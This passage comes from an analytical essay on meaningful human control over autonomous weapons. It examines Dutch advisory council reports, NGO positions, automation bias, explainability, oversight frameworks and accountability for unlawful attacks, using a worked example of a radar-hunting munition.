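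In phase 6, staff use photographs and intercepted radio traffic to find out what the munition hit and whether it harmed anyone else. If it hit the wrong ship, they can change the settings or stop using it.

The munition determined which boat it struck, where and when, and people decided everything else. The councils would probably have accepted the mission, since they thought autonomous weapons would generally satisfy humanitarian law on the high seas.

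Suppose, though, that one boat surrenders 30 minutes into the 50, and its crew leave the radar on while they wait for the navy to collect them. Attacking people who have surrendered is unlawful, and a helicopter crew who saw the white flag would hold their fire. The munition cannot recognise a surrender, and nobody can call it off. The officer's decision may still have been lawful, because that depends on what the officer could reasonably have known and done at the time. A shorter time limit would have reduced the risk but not removed it.

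Suppose instead the commander draws the search area around a harbour town where civilian ships use similar radars. Staff could go through the same six phases, with people making decisions at the same points. A competent legal adviser should stop the mission in phase 4, if not before. If nobody stops it, the attack will be unlawful even though people were in the wider loop throughout.

### Control over each attack

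States have not agreed on what people should control. Various states have proposed the weapon, its critical functions, the attack, the targeting process and the final decision to use force, according to Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020). The councils chose the targeting process, while two non-governmental organisations they discussed wanted control closer to the strike.

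Article 36 told the expert meeting in May 2014 that the principles of humanity can require "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". It wanted states to agree on a new legal instrument prohibiting weapons that do not allow human control over individual attacks, and any attack that lacks it. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland also spoke strongly in favour of such control.

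How far this is from the Dutch position depends on what counts as an individual attack. An officer reasoned about the attack in the example and set its limits if it begins when the crew launch the munition, but not if the attack is only the dive into a particular boat. Humanitarian law gives some guidance. The councils explained that a commander assessing proportionality counts a series of directly related attacks as one, but may not treat a whole area as one target if it contains only a few scattered military targets among a concentration of civilians. A single decision can therefore cover an empty stretch of sea more easily than a town.

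An essay published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that the gap is smaller than it appears. Its author, who worked on meaningful human control with Richard Moyes of Article 36, writes that Moyes's original arguments did not require physical control over the weapon. The essay counts the processes and doctrines that people create to manage war as part of human control, and treats a weapon that does not comply with them as impermissible. This is close to the wider loop, although the essay allows for new rules as well as existing ones.

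The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which advocates a total ban on fully autonomous weapons, asked for more. At the same meeting in 2014, it argued that a commander should have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and be able to notice and respond to any changes since the attack was planned. It also wanted a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. That requirement would rule out every autonomous weapon in the Dutch sense, even one used in an empty sea.

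The councils replied that people have used weapons without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult. Only modern weapons made it possible to redirect a projectile or abort an attack, so the councils saw no reason to make this ability a condition of human control. They thought an assessment of control should cover the whole targeting process, because the human intention to use lethal force plays a vital role in that process.

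They could also point to some support from Heyns. In April 2015 he discussed the argument that a person who programs a weapon for a defined area and a limited time has already assessed military necessity and proportionality, and has thereby exercised a form of control. According to the councils, he saw this as a potentially useful way to interpret meaningful human control.

### The catapult and the F-16

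The catapult is a poor example of how armed forces work now. In *Autonomous weapons*, Ekelhof (2018) gives a better one, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The bomb uses satellite signals to steer itself to a set of coordinates.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons and a weather forecast. Staff at a higher level have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound, and the bomb's computer suggests when to release it. The pilot presses the switch, probably without seeing the compound or its surroundings. Because the expected civilian harm is low, the pilot may not have to ask for permission over the radio. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law during the flight.

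Article 36 has said that pressing a fire button in response to a computer, without cognitive clarity or awareness, is not substantive human control. The councils likewise dismissed the idea that an operator controls a weapon by pressing a button when it lights up, with no other information. Ekelhof's pilot comes uncomfortably close to this, although the briefing provides some knowledge of the target. Ekelhof answers that control is "distributed" among the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate damage and choose weapons, so it is a mistake to look for it in the cockpit. In her view, the armed forces as an organisation have to ensure that this control is meaningful.

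The case shows that the councils were right to reject ICRAC's standard in its literal form. Neither the pilot nor a distant commander has full awareness of the compound at the moment of release, yet few people would say that nobody controls the strike. The case also supports the councils' decision to look beyond the last person in the chain. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof cites research by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, on drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The research found that reducing civilian casualties depends on the entire engagement process, including planning and training, and not only on the aircraft's characteristics.

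The comparison with an autonomous weapon fails in one respect, however. The F-16 pilot does not need to know much about the compound because other people have identified that particular compound, checked the intelligence and estimated the harm to the people around it. In the radar example, nobody has done this for the boat that the munition hits. Even with their combined knowledge, the officer, the analysts, the lawyers and the commander could not say which boat it would be.

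Like the pilot, a catapult crew chose their target, and the only thing they did not know was what happened at the wall while the stone was in the air. The people who launch the munition, by contrast, do not know the individual target, its location or the time of the strike. The councils' reply therefore answers the demand for perfect knowledge, but not the milder demand that someone should have considered the particular target. The councils partly conceded this difference when they wrote that people have less control over an autonomous weapon after activation than over one that needs continuous operation, and that deploying an autonomous weapon requires more detailed information.

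Ekelhof's and Roorda's work is also less independent of the councils than it may seem. Ekelhof attended the 2015 committee's meetings as an observer when she was a PhD student, and the Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned her later research. Roorda thanked both her and Terry Gill, a member of the committee, for their comments. These ties don't make their account of targeting wrong, and Ekelhof's fieldwork is valuable evidence, but it would be a mistake to treat the councils, Ekelhof and Roorda as three independent sources for the wider loop.

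### Does the wider loop exclude any weapon?

Roorda gives the best argument that control exercised before launch is real control. Every weapon has a point after which people can no longer influence its direct violent effects. For a sniper's rifle, that point is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes after launch, when there is no longer time to reprogram it. For an unmanned platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, it is the platform's launch, even though the platform fires its own munitions later.

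The person who lets the process pass this point must judge whether the expected effects will be lawful. Roorda lists what that person needs to know: the current situation, how the weapon is likely to behave, what may change before it takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If not convinced, they can shrink the area, shorten the mission, narrow the types of target, collect more intelligence or cancel the attack. The law requires a lawful result but leaves open how the attacker achieves it, so the weapon itself does not have to understand proportionality. A crude weapon may therefore be lawful in an empty sea, while a sophisticated one may need tighter limits because a commander may find it harder to predict.

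This convincingly answers critics who assume that a machine must be able to apply the law itself. But Roorda also concludes, as the councils did not, that the concept of meaningful human control seems redundant if its elements are what anyone needs to use any weapon lawfully. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* makes the same complaint about requiring combatants to gather information about an attack, which the law already does. The councils agreed that the concept derives from existing law and practice, but still thought it useful as a benchmark for designing and reviewing weapons.

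Meaningful human control can serve as a benchmark only if some weapons fail it, and requiring a person only in the wider loop would exclude hardly any. Under the 2015 definition, people must have decided to deploy an autonomous weapon, so every such weapon has a person in the wider loop. This is true of the munition whether it is used over open water or over the harbour town. Only a fully autonomous weapon in the 2015 sense would fail, and the councils doubted that any state would want to build one.

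The councils asked for informed and conscious decisions, not just a person's presence in the wider loop. They held that human control is stronger when the weapon's task is narrow, its surroundings change little, its mission is short and its mobility is limited. These conditions distinguish use on the open sea from use in a town. Whether control is meaningful depends almost entirely on them, since the loop only identifies the people who have to meet them.

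The weakness is most serious when targets appear unexpectedly. In a working paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) called the Dutch approach "overly permissive" and "largely unhelpful with regard to dynamic targeting". In deliberate targeting, military staff have prepared a specific target, such as a particular vehicle at a known location. In dynamic targeting, they have approved only a type of target, and one then appears. Roorda explains that in the second case staff must collect more data about the individual target, and someone with the authority must approve the engagement. A weapon that searches for its own targets is most useful in this second case, but people approve every target of the type in advance and the weapon's sensors replace the extra data, so no person reviews the individual target before the attack.

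Such missions are common. Ekelhof reports that NATO countries overestimated their targeting capacity in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State, and learned that they could run out of prepared targets within days or at most weeks. A force that has run out mostly reacts to events. In self-defence, the elaborate targeting process does not take place, so any control over a system like the Goalkeeper has to come from its settings, its operators and decisions made long before the attack.

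Amoroso and Tamburrini also criticised the other extreme, a uniform protocol of human control for every weapon and every use, as overly restrictive. Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology likewise argues that it can be permissible to use weapons that select and engage targets with no human input or oversight at the time. A stricter version of the Dutch approach could therefore require that, before launch, the person responsible is able to assess every object the weapon might plausibly attack. An officer who sent the munition over the harbour town could not meet this requirement, but the officer in the sea example could, at least for a short mission, because only enemy missile boats carry the radar and recent surveillance shows few other ships.

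### Software inside the wider loop

Even this stricter version assumes that people do the work in the earlier phases. In 2015 the councils said that transferring command functions to computers might erode human control in the long term. By 2018 Ekelhof was describing software that was already entering the targeting process through the intelligence branch. Drones were producing so much video that armed forces could process only 10 to 15 per cent of it. The US Department of Defense had set up Project Maven to automate part of this work, beginning with software that identifies and labels activity in the footage.

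Debates about autonomous weapons tend to leave out software of this kind because it carries no weapon. Ekelhof considers that a mistake, since the software can influence which targets reach the approved list. It may determine which images an analyst sees and whether a label reads "combatant" or "hostile intent", and later versions could propose targets themselves. A decision early in the chain limits what people can decide later. Good software may also strengthen human control by giving people a better picture of the area, so the effect depends on how armed forces use it.

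The F-16 pilot could rely on the briefing because people had studied the compound. If software had picked the compound and staff had approved it after a brief look, the pilot would have received the same kind of target package and could not have told the difference.

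## What makes human control meaningful

The AIV and CAVV did not regard every form of human control as meaningful. In their example, an operator who knows only that a button has lit up does not have meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a similar case, in which a person in a room presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. This person authorises every shot but has no idea what the weapon will hit, or why. Requiring a human to approve each attack is therefore not enough to make control meaningful. At the other extreme, Horowitz and Scharre put someone who kills an enemy fighter with a sword or bare hands. Most modern weapons fall in between.

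### The three components

Horowitz and Scharre, whose three classes of "loop" the councils had also borrowed, divide meaningful human control into three components. The councils adopted them with small changes:

1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the use of force is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed the weapon well and tested it in realistic conditions, and its users have the training to deploy it judiciously.

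The button operator does not meet the first two conditions. The weapon might still meet the third, because it can be well engineered and thoroughly tested even if the operator knows nothing about the target.

Under the first component, a commander's decision may not be arbitrary, but commanders do not have to gather the information themselves. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and the councils accepted this as long as the instruments provide enough information for a lawful decision. Commanders cannot follow an autonomous weapon's attacks on individual targets, so they must determine before launch whether everything the weapon may do will be lawful. In the earlier example of the munition that hunts enemy missile boats by their radar, the officer in charge must know that someone has counted the fishing boats in the search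 area, and how long ago, but need not have counted them personally.

The second component covers three kinds of knowledge. Commanders must know that the target is legitimate and that any harm to civilians will be proportionate. They must know how reliable the weapon is in the situation, what its technical limits are and which surroundings suit it. They must also know whether there are civilians or civilian objects in the area. The councils considered observation by military personnel on the spot important for this. Commanders need enough information to judge whether this use of this weapon is lawful, and how much that takes depends on the attack. Horowitz and Scharre add that nobody in the chain needs the complete picture, but that relying on colleagues "does not mean blind trust".

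The third component extends control to people who may never see a battlefield, such as the weapon's designers. They have to make sure that the weapon presents relevant information promptly and in an organised way when someone must decide. The councils cited the engineer and philosopher Jason Millar, who pointed to research showing that even background noise or a dirty workplace can make people's ethical decisions less consistent. The American directive on autonomy in weapons, which Horowitz and Scharre summarise, also requires tests against adversaries who adapt, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and protection against tampering. For a commander, this means knowing the test results and refusing to use the weapon in conditions the tests did not cover.

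The councils improved the wording of this component. In the original, design, testing and training serve to "ensure effective control over the use of the weapon", which is circular in a definition of control. The councils referred instead to judicious deployment and added that testing must take place in a realistic operational environment.

Horowitz and Scharre derived the components by comparing what advocates of human control had written with how armed forces already use weapons, from soldiers storming a building to ships firing at targets beyond the horizon. They insisted that a practical definition could not rule out weapons that people use today without controversy. This keeps the standard realistic but makes it more useful for identifying new problems than for criticizing current practice.

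The councils' three components do not include enough time to deliberate. ICRAC, the committee that wanted a commander to have full awareness of the target area, had also asked for it, and the councils quoted the philosopher Peter Asaro to the same effect. The omission matters a great deal when someone has to approve targets as fast as a computer proposes them, though little when an officer plans a mission hours ahead.

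### Control, judgment and predictability

The councils considered two other concepts, judgment and predictability, and found both too narrow. The United States chose the word "judgment". The councils agreed that people exercise judgment throughout the design, purchase and use of a weapon, and that control always includes it. But they thought that judgment can exist without control and that the word suggests supervision. They gave no example, but a commander might think hard about a poorly tested weapon, conclude that it will probably work as intended and launch it. That commander has exercised judgment but may have very little control over what happens next.

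The councils used "predictability" to mean that a commander can foresee what might happen, though not exactly what will. It depends on the surroundings as well as the weapon, since even a reliable weapon can have unexpected effects in a crowded area. However, predictability alone doesn't require anyone to make a considered decision, because the button operator's weapon may be perfectly predictable.

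The councils also preferred "control" because they saw an international consensus emerging around it. That was optimistic, given that the French had just called the concept too vague. Their argument about scope is better. Predictability, however, is more important to their account than their ranking of the concepts suggests. Later in the same chapter they wrote that meaningful human control ends when people can no longer predict how a weapon will behave. People must be able to anticipate the weapon's behaviour in a given situation and explain it afterwards from their knowledge of how it works. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* gives predictability a similar place as one of five facets of control, alongside awareness, weaponeering (fitting the weapon to the target), control of the context, and accountability.

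### A standard and not a new rule

Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two views of what meaningful human control adds to the law. The first is that it is a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with the existing rules. The second, which they call maximalist, is that it is a separate rule alongside distinction and proportionality, so a weapon that satisfied every other rule would still be unlawful if people lacked meaningful control over it.

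In 2015 the councils called meaningful human control a standard that derives from existing law and from practices such as the targeting process, and saw no need to turn it into a new legal norm. They suggested an interpretative guide, perhaps under the CCW, in which states could collect good practices.

The standard is most clearly useful in Article 36 reviews, the legal checks of new weapons. The councils wanted reviewers to examine whether the human control built into a weapon's design adequately guarantees that its users will comply with the law. Reviewers could then object to a weapon whose screen shows the operator too little information, before anyone has used it unlawfully. This partly answers Roorda's complaint that the concept is redundant, since engineers need to know what the attacker's display should show, even though the law already obliges the attacker to be informed.

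Advocates of a separate rule requiring meaningful human control worry about accountability, moral responsibility and weapons that nobody can restrain. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem would remain if a weapon met all existing requirements. The councils' answer is not entirely consistent. In their legal analysis, they treated control as a means of complying with other rules, so an attack that complied with those rules would be lawful even without meaningful control. But in their chapter on ethics, they wrote that people should not use autonomous weapons over which they no longer have meaningful control, and they made no exception for lawful attacks.

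### Four factors that weaken control

The three components describe what people need, but not what makes it hard to get. The councils drew on the British organisation Article 36 to explain the difficulty. Article 36 had argued that the risk to civilians rises, and human control over the consequences falls, when an autonomous weapon operates for longer, covers a wider area, uses broader target criteria, or works where more people and objects might match those criteria. The councils illustrated the last factor with a weapon that recognises vehicles by their shape and heat and might attack a school bus in a populated area.

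A simple calculation shows how the factors combine:

*expected wrong matches = look-alike objects per square kilometre × area searched × chance of a false match*

For the radar-hunting munition, the look-alikes are civilian ships whose radars resemble those of the missile boats. The search area in the example was 40 by 30 kilometres, or 1,200 square kilometres, and the mission lasted up to 90 minutes. The other figures below are invented. In the basic case, six civilian ships are in the area at some point during the mission, or 0.005 per square kilometre, and the munition mistakes one such radar in a hundred for a military one.

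| Mission | Look-alikes per km² | Area in km² | Chance of a false match | Expected wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.005 | 1,200 | 1% | 0.06 |
| Area twice as large | 0.005 | 2,400 | 1% | 0.12 |
| Longer mission, during which 12 more ships sail in | 0.015 | 1,200 | 1% | 0.18 |
| Broader radar criteria | 0.005 | 1,200 | 5% | 0.30 |
| Waters around a busy harbour | 0.100 | 1,200 | 1% | 1.20 |

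The formula has no separate term for duration, but duration matters because ships move. A longer search exposes more ships to the munition and makes the officer's last surveillance picture older. Broader criteria can raise two terms at once, because more kinds of ship then count as look-alikes.

Because the terms are multiplied, doubling the density, the area and the chance of error together makes the result eight times as large, and a very low value for one term can offset high values for the others. If there are no civilian ships, even a huge search area produces no wrong matches of this kind. This supports the councils' relaxed view of autonomous weapons on the high seas.

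The munition can dive only once and may find a missile boat first, so the expected number is not the number of ships it will hit. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one civilian ship in the area would trigger a false match is about 6 per cent in the basic case and about 70 per cent near the harbour. But these errors are often not independent, because a munition that misreads one model of civilian radar will probably misread every ship that carries that model. The formula also gives equal weight to a fishing boat and a full ferry, so it cannot replace an assessment of proportionality.

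A commander can directly change the place, the area and the time limit, and perhaps narrow the criteria. The munition's developers have to estimate the chance of a false match from tests, and they need many tests to show that it is low. If the munition made no mistakes in 300 independent trials against civilian radars, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate was below about 1 per cent. They could not be that confident if the radars at sea differed from those in the trials.

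### Control during development and procurement

In their second report, the AIV and CAVV described meaningful human control as "sufficient and effective control" by the people who decide on a weapon's use, who need at least a basic understanding of the information and the context. The councils applied this to semi-autonomous weapons, which in 2021 meant any weapons that have some autonomy but can still be under meaningful human control. Their main addition was to look for control well before the targeting process begins.

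This idea came from Boutin (2021), *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper the CAVV commissioned from the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague. The paper divides a weapon's life into three stages. During development, engineers write and test the software and decide how the weapon will present information to its users. During procurement, the state tests and certifies the weapon and carries out the Article 36 review. During deployment, commanders make the strategic and operational decisions, operators carry them out, and both depend on maintenance and continued monitoring of the weapon's performance.

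Boutin suggests moving some critical human decisions earlier, to the design, testing, purchase and deployment of the weapon. A weapon may select a target in a split second from millions of data points, and the soldier who must accept or reject that choice will have little information they can use in the time available. In Boutin's view, operators therefore "cannot be expected to meaningfully control or supervise complex data-driven systems". The councils turned this suggestion into a general rule that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process people should exercise control over it.

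The councils also wanted several people, including politicians, to share control. A government could decide, for instance, that its forces may use a certain weapon only at sea, only for defence or never against people. The Dutch government informs parliament of most military missions in an "Article 100 letter", and the councils thought these letters should include more information about the autonomous weapons a mission may involve.

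The rule works well for decisions that do not depend on the day of the attack. The munition's developers can make it switch off outside its search area, and buyers can reject it if it mistakes common civilian radars for targets. But neither can know whether a ferry will change its route that day. Early control can therefore make the later decision easier, but somebody still has to supply the knowledge of context that the second component requires.

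BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* raises a stronger objection, which concerns weapons that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It argues that what such a weapon does depends partly on its own reasoning about the situation it meets, so the gap between human judgment before deployment and the outcome on the battlefield is too wide. Supervision during the mission does not solve this, because no person can follow thousands of streams of data, and a second AI system that did so would need supervision too. If this is right, the councils' rule fails for the most autonomous weapons, the ones it relies on early control to govern. The rule may still work for a munition that reacts to one radar signal in the same way every time.

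### The criteria of 2021

The councils also drew up a list of "possible criteria for regulation", using work by the ICRC, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Amoroso and Tamburrini. The list covers Article 36's four factors and adds the type of target, the opponent's ability to interfere, and the interaction between people and the machine. The last column below shows how these criteria apply to the munition over open water.

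| Criterion | When the councils would accept more autonomy | The radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The weapon only defends, and fires at incoming projectiles; force against people needs more human control | It attacks boats with crews on board |
| Duration | The deployment is short | 90 minutes |
| Area | The area is limited and the targets are clearly defined | 1,200 km² and one class of boat |
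| Circumstances | Few civilians are present, or the state keeps them out; the opponent is not there to interfere | Few civilian ships, but the opponent is present and may try to deceive the sensor |
| Human-machine interaction | Users understand the effects; the weapon switches off if it malfunctions or exceeds its planned time or area; operators can watch from a distance and intervene | It drops into the sea when its time is up, but nobody can watch it or intervene |

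The final criterion is hard to reconcile with the first report. In 2015, the councils rejected ICRAC's demand for a means of aborting an attack, because only modern, advanced weapons have made this possible. Six years later, they wrote that operators should be able to monitor a weapon remotely and intervene, especially when it may use lethal force. No weapon that meets the abort condition of their definition can satisfy this criterion, but the councils kept the definition without commenting on the conflict. The new criterion is the better safeguard, since it would have saved the crew in the earlier example who surrendered while the munition was in the air.

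The criterion is also in tension with Boutin's doubts about operators. An operator's ability to intervene adds little control if the weapon acts too fast for anyone to understand what it is doing. The councils raised but did not answer the related question of whether a person must explicitly approve each target or only be able to block an attack that the system proposes.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

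The value of either arrangement depends on how people treat a computer's advice. The councils feared that automation bias, the tendency to trust such advice too much, could make meaningful human control "an empty promise". They wanted developers to reduce this bias through better design, and the armed forces to assess those efforts when they buy a weapon and include them in contracts. Boutin similarly says that when operators tend to follow a system's recommendations, their control is formally meaningful but superficial in practice.

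Nobody approves individual targets for a weapon like the munition, so the bias would appear earlier. For example, a commander might trust a software estimate of civilian shipping too much. The bias is a more immediate problem with decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and propose targets for people to approve. SIPRI (2025) found that these systems raise some issues that the talks on autonomous weapons have neglected, and recommended that states consider whether a separate international process is needed.

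Research from 2026 gives a mixed picture of how people respond to such systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the American public. It examines automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is good. Defense One (2026) reported that the cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken system. West Point had made AI a special focus of its teaching in 2024–25. The result is encouraging for the councils' emphasis on training, although cadets differ from the general public in many other ways.

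An article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) goes further and argues that claims about automation bias in targeting often lack empirical evidence. Its author ran an experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision-support system. This result is closer to aversion to automation than to bias toward it. Such aversion can also be harmful, because a commander who distrusts software may ignore a correct warning that a building is full of civilians.

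*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes the opposite view, arguing that on-the-loop supervision turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions, as automation bias combines with short decision times and the speed of the machines. The experiments do not refute this, because a participant who weighs one strike in a study is in a very different position from an officer handling the fiftieth proposal of a night shift. They do suggest that blind trust is not inevitable, and that time and workload deserve as much attention as the psychology of the individual operator. The councils' three components do not include time.

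War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which an AI-supported workflow narrows a commander's options before the commander is aware that anyone has made a choice. In ordinary automation bias, by contrast, the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. Training and scepticism do little against the triage trap. The article blames institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty, and warns that they will fix the wrong thing if they treat the problem as a software fault. The councils' life-cycle approach is useful here because it directs attention to the people who set up the workflow. Their account of automation bias is too narrow to cover the trap because it concerns operators' confidence.

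### Explainable AI

The councils recommended that Dutch policy on these weapons start from explainable AI, meaning methods that let people understand how a system reaches its results. They wanted the software, and the models and data behind it, to be explainable "at all times". When a system proposes a solution in a complex situation, it should be able to show coherently how it got there, so that a person can check the proposal against the law and ethical guidelines. This builds on the 2015 requirement that people be able to explain a weapon's behaviour afterwards.

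Explanations are most useful to people who have time to study them. A reviewer who learns that a network recognises missile boats partly by the waves around them can ask for more tests in calm water. For an operator with ten seconds to decide, an explanation is one more thing to read, and a plausible one may only make a wrong proposal more convincing. A munition out of radio contact could not send anyone an explanation during the mission.

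Evidence from civilian settings suggests that explanations do not reliably prevent automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported this bias and four that did not. In many of the nine, paid online workers performed tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias involved experts doing tasks that fitted their work, and other studies of this kind found much weaker evidence of it. The survey attributes much of the bias to participants who had no incentive to review the recommendations properly. Military staff have expertise and a strong reason to care, but they may lack the time to review recommendations properly.

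### Criteria without thresholds

The 2021 criteria indicate whether each factor supports or weakens meaningful human control, but they don't set limits for commanders. "Limited" duration could mean 90 minutes or nine days. Two states could in good faith apply the criteria to the same munition and reach opposite conclusions. The councils largely conceded this, writing that a rule requiring meaningful human control for lawful use is not specific enough to determine in practice whether such control exists. They called for more detailed rules.

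Fixed limits would also create difficulties. A two-hour maximum would be needlessly strict over an empty ocean and far too lenient beside a harbour, because one factor can offset another. A limit on expected wrong matches would account for this, but it would depend on the attacker's own estimates of shipping density and error rates, which outsiders can rarely check. Humanitarian law has no numerical threshold for proportionality either.

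*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) nevertheless proposes giving each cyber weapon a numerical score for meaningful human control. A state could escape responsibility for harm the weapon caused only if the score had exceeded a set threshold at deployment and the weapon had acted outside its programmed limits. This would allow a clear yes or no, but it would also encourage states to design for the score. A single score can also hide a serious weakness in one component behind strength in another, as it might if the button operator's weapon scored well for testing.

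In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini take a more promising approach. They propose "if-then" rules instead of a single level of control for all weapons. The "if" part describes the weapon's task and surroundings, and the "then" part prescribes what people must do. In one example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, people must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it. They base the rules on three roles they want to reserve for humans: preventing a malfunction from harming civilians, remaining legally answerable for the attack, and making the moral decisions about others' lives and property.

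Rules of this kind give a definite answer, though they do not measure control. The councils had most of what they needed to write such rules. For instance, they could have required a person to approve each target if civilian objects in the search area may match the target criteria. Under that rule, the munition could search for and attack targets over open water without this approval only if its users had good grounds to believe that no civilian ship in the area carried a similar radar. States would still argue about what counts as good grounds, but that question is narrower than what "meaningful" means.

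### Verdiesen's oversight framework

Some researchers doubt that a better account of control would be enough. Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2020), in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a framework for "comprehensive human oversight", which Verdiesen developed further in the 2024 thesis. It has three layers. The technical layer concerns the weapon itself, the socio-technical layer the people who operate it, and the governance layer the institutions that supervise them. Each layer has instruments for use before, during and after deployment, which makes nine blocks. Verdiesen filled them with instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use:

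| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate | Targeting process | Post-mission review |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement | Forward air control | After-action report |
| Technical | Weapon control status | Guided missiles | Battle damage assessment |

The grid helps show what an autonomous weapon removes. A forward air controller can direct an aircraft's attack while it is under way, but nobody can direct an autonomous munition after launch. Verdiesen identifies a second gap, in the governance layer during deployment. The targeting process fills that block of the grid, but the armed forces run it themselves, and no independent institution monitors what happens. A later review therefore cannot independently confirm the military's account of its own conduct.

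Verdiesen gives three reasons why meaningful human control is not enough. The first two are that disciplines understand control differently and that the literature has not produced a consistent, usable concept. The third is that control in the usual military and engineering sense includes the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which people lose once they have launched an autonomous weapon. This reason depends on the abort condition in the Dutch definition, which Verdiesen adopted, and on a narrower idea of control than the councils had. The councils would answer that the officer exercised control by setting the area, the criteria and the time limit. Verdiesen's call for an independent monitor does not depend on this dispute. It addresses a gap in the councils' life-cycle model, which includes continued monitoring during deployment but does not require anyone outside the chain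 of command to do it.

The thesis also shows how to turn abstract requirements into conditions that people can check. Verdiesen modelled the planning of a drone flight and its evaluation afterwards, using observable conditions such as whether the drone stayed out of a restricted zone. These conditions are more concrete than most of the councils' criteria, though they suit geographical limits better than judgements about proportionality. Verdiesen acknowledges that the framework still needs rigorous validation and that the thesis applies it only to an airborne weapon. The simulation also assumes that nobody can communicate with the drone in flight, so it does not fill the gap during deployment. For a weapon like the munition, an independent monitor could inspect the settings before launch and the records afterwards, but could not see what happened in between unless the weapon sent back data.

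## Who answers for an unlawful attack

A munition's records could show that it had sunk a ferry without establishing who should answer for it. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), published six months before the first Dutch report, argued that often nobody would be accountable. The AIV and CAVV rejected that view in 2015 and accepted part of it in 2021.

### The argument for an accountability gap

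Human Rights Watch, which wrote its report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued from five premises:

1. Serious violations of humanitarian law require the punishment of a person, both to deter others and to give victims justice.
2. The weapon cannot be that person, because it has no intentions and cannot experience punishment.
3. The people who deploy the weapon are directly guilty only if they intend a crime, and they will usually not have foreseen what it did.
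4. Commanders answer for the crimes of their subordinates only under conditions that a machine cannot meet.
5. Programmers and manufacturers rarely intend or foresee the harm either, and victims would seldom win a civil suit against them or the armed forces.

It concluded that such weapons could do things that would be war crimes if a soldier did them deliberately, that no person would answer for those acts, and that states should therefore ban the weapons. To illustrate the fifth premise, it cited the case of the Iranian airliner shot down by the American warship USS Vincennes. The passengers' heirs could not sue the US government, and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon was also immune, because the shooting was a combat activity.

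The argument is about personal accountability. Human Rights Watch thought it would be relatively easy to hold the state responsible. It had also told the first expert meeting in Geneva that someone who intentionally used such a weapon to commit a war crime could presumably face criminal charges (Human Rights Watch, 2014). It was concerned about cases in which the weapon unexpectedly commits an unlawful act.

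The AIV and CAVV summarised the argument more broadly, as the claim that individuals could no longer be held responsible for mistakes or violations. This version is easier to refute. They attributed it to ICRAC as well, but ICRAC (2015) gave other reasons for a ban in its closing statement to the April 2015 meeting, including human dignity, arms races and the weapons' inability to comply with the law.

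### The reply of 2015

The councils said that accountability for an unlawful attack shifts to the commander who orders the weapon's deployment and potentially to the person who activates it. They expected people to stay in the wider loop for at least ten years, so every attack would result from someone's decision to deploy the weapon. That decision is itself unlawful without sufficient certainty that the attack will respect humanitarian law. The councils thought an accountability gap could arise only with a fully autonomous weapon in the 2015 sense, because people would no longer be in the wider loop.

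This reply shows that there is always someone to question, but not that a court could convict them. Criminal guilt depends on a person's state of mind as well as their actions. The officer who ordered the launch may be no guiltier than a driver whose brakes fail without warning. The councils recognised this and considered four situations: deliberate unlawful use, reckless use, crimes by subordinates, and failures nobody could foresee.

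### Deliberate and reckless use

Responsibility is easier to assign when an unlawful attack is deliberate. If an officer programs the radar-hunting munition with the signal of a ferry's radar, ordinary criminal law applies, and the settings help to prove intent. Criminal law also applies to a hacker who redirects the munition, though prosecutors may struggle to prove who did it.

Suppose an officer sends the munition over the harbour town after reading that civilian ships there carry similar radars. The officer wants to hit missile boats, not ferries, but foresees a substantial risk of a criminal result and knowingly accepts it. Lawyers call this state of mind *dolus eventualis*. It falls between intention and negligence, in which a person overlooks a risk they should have seen.

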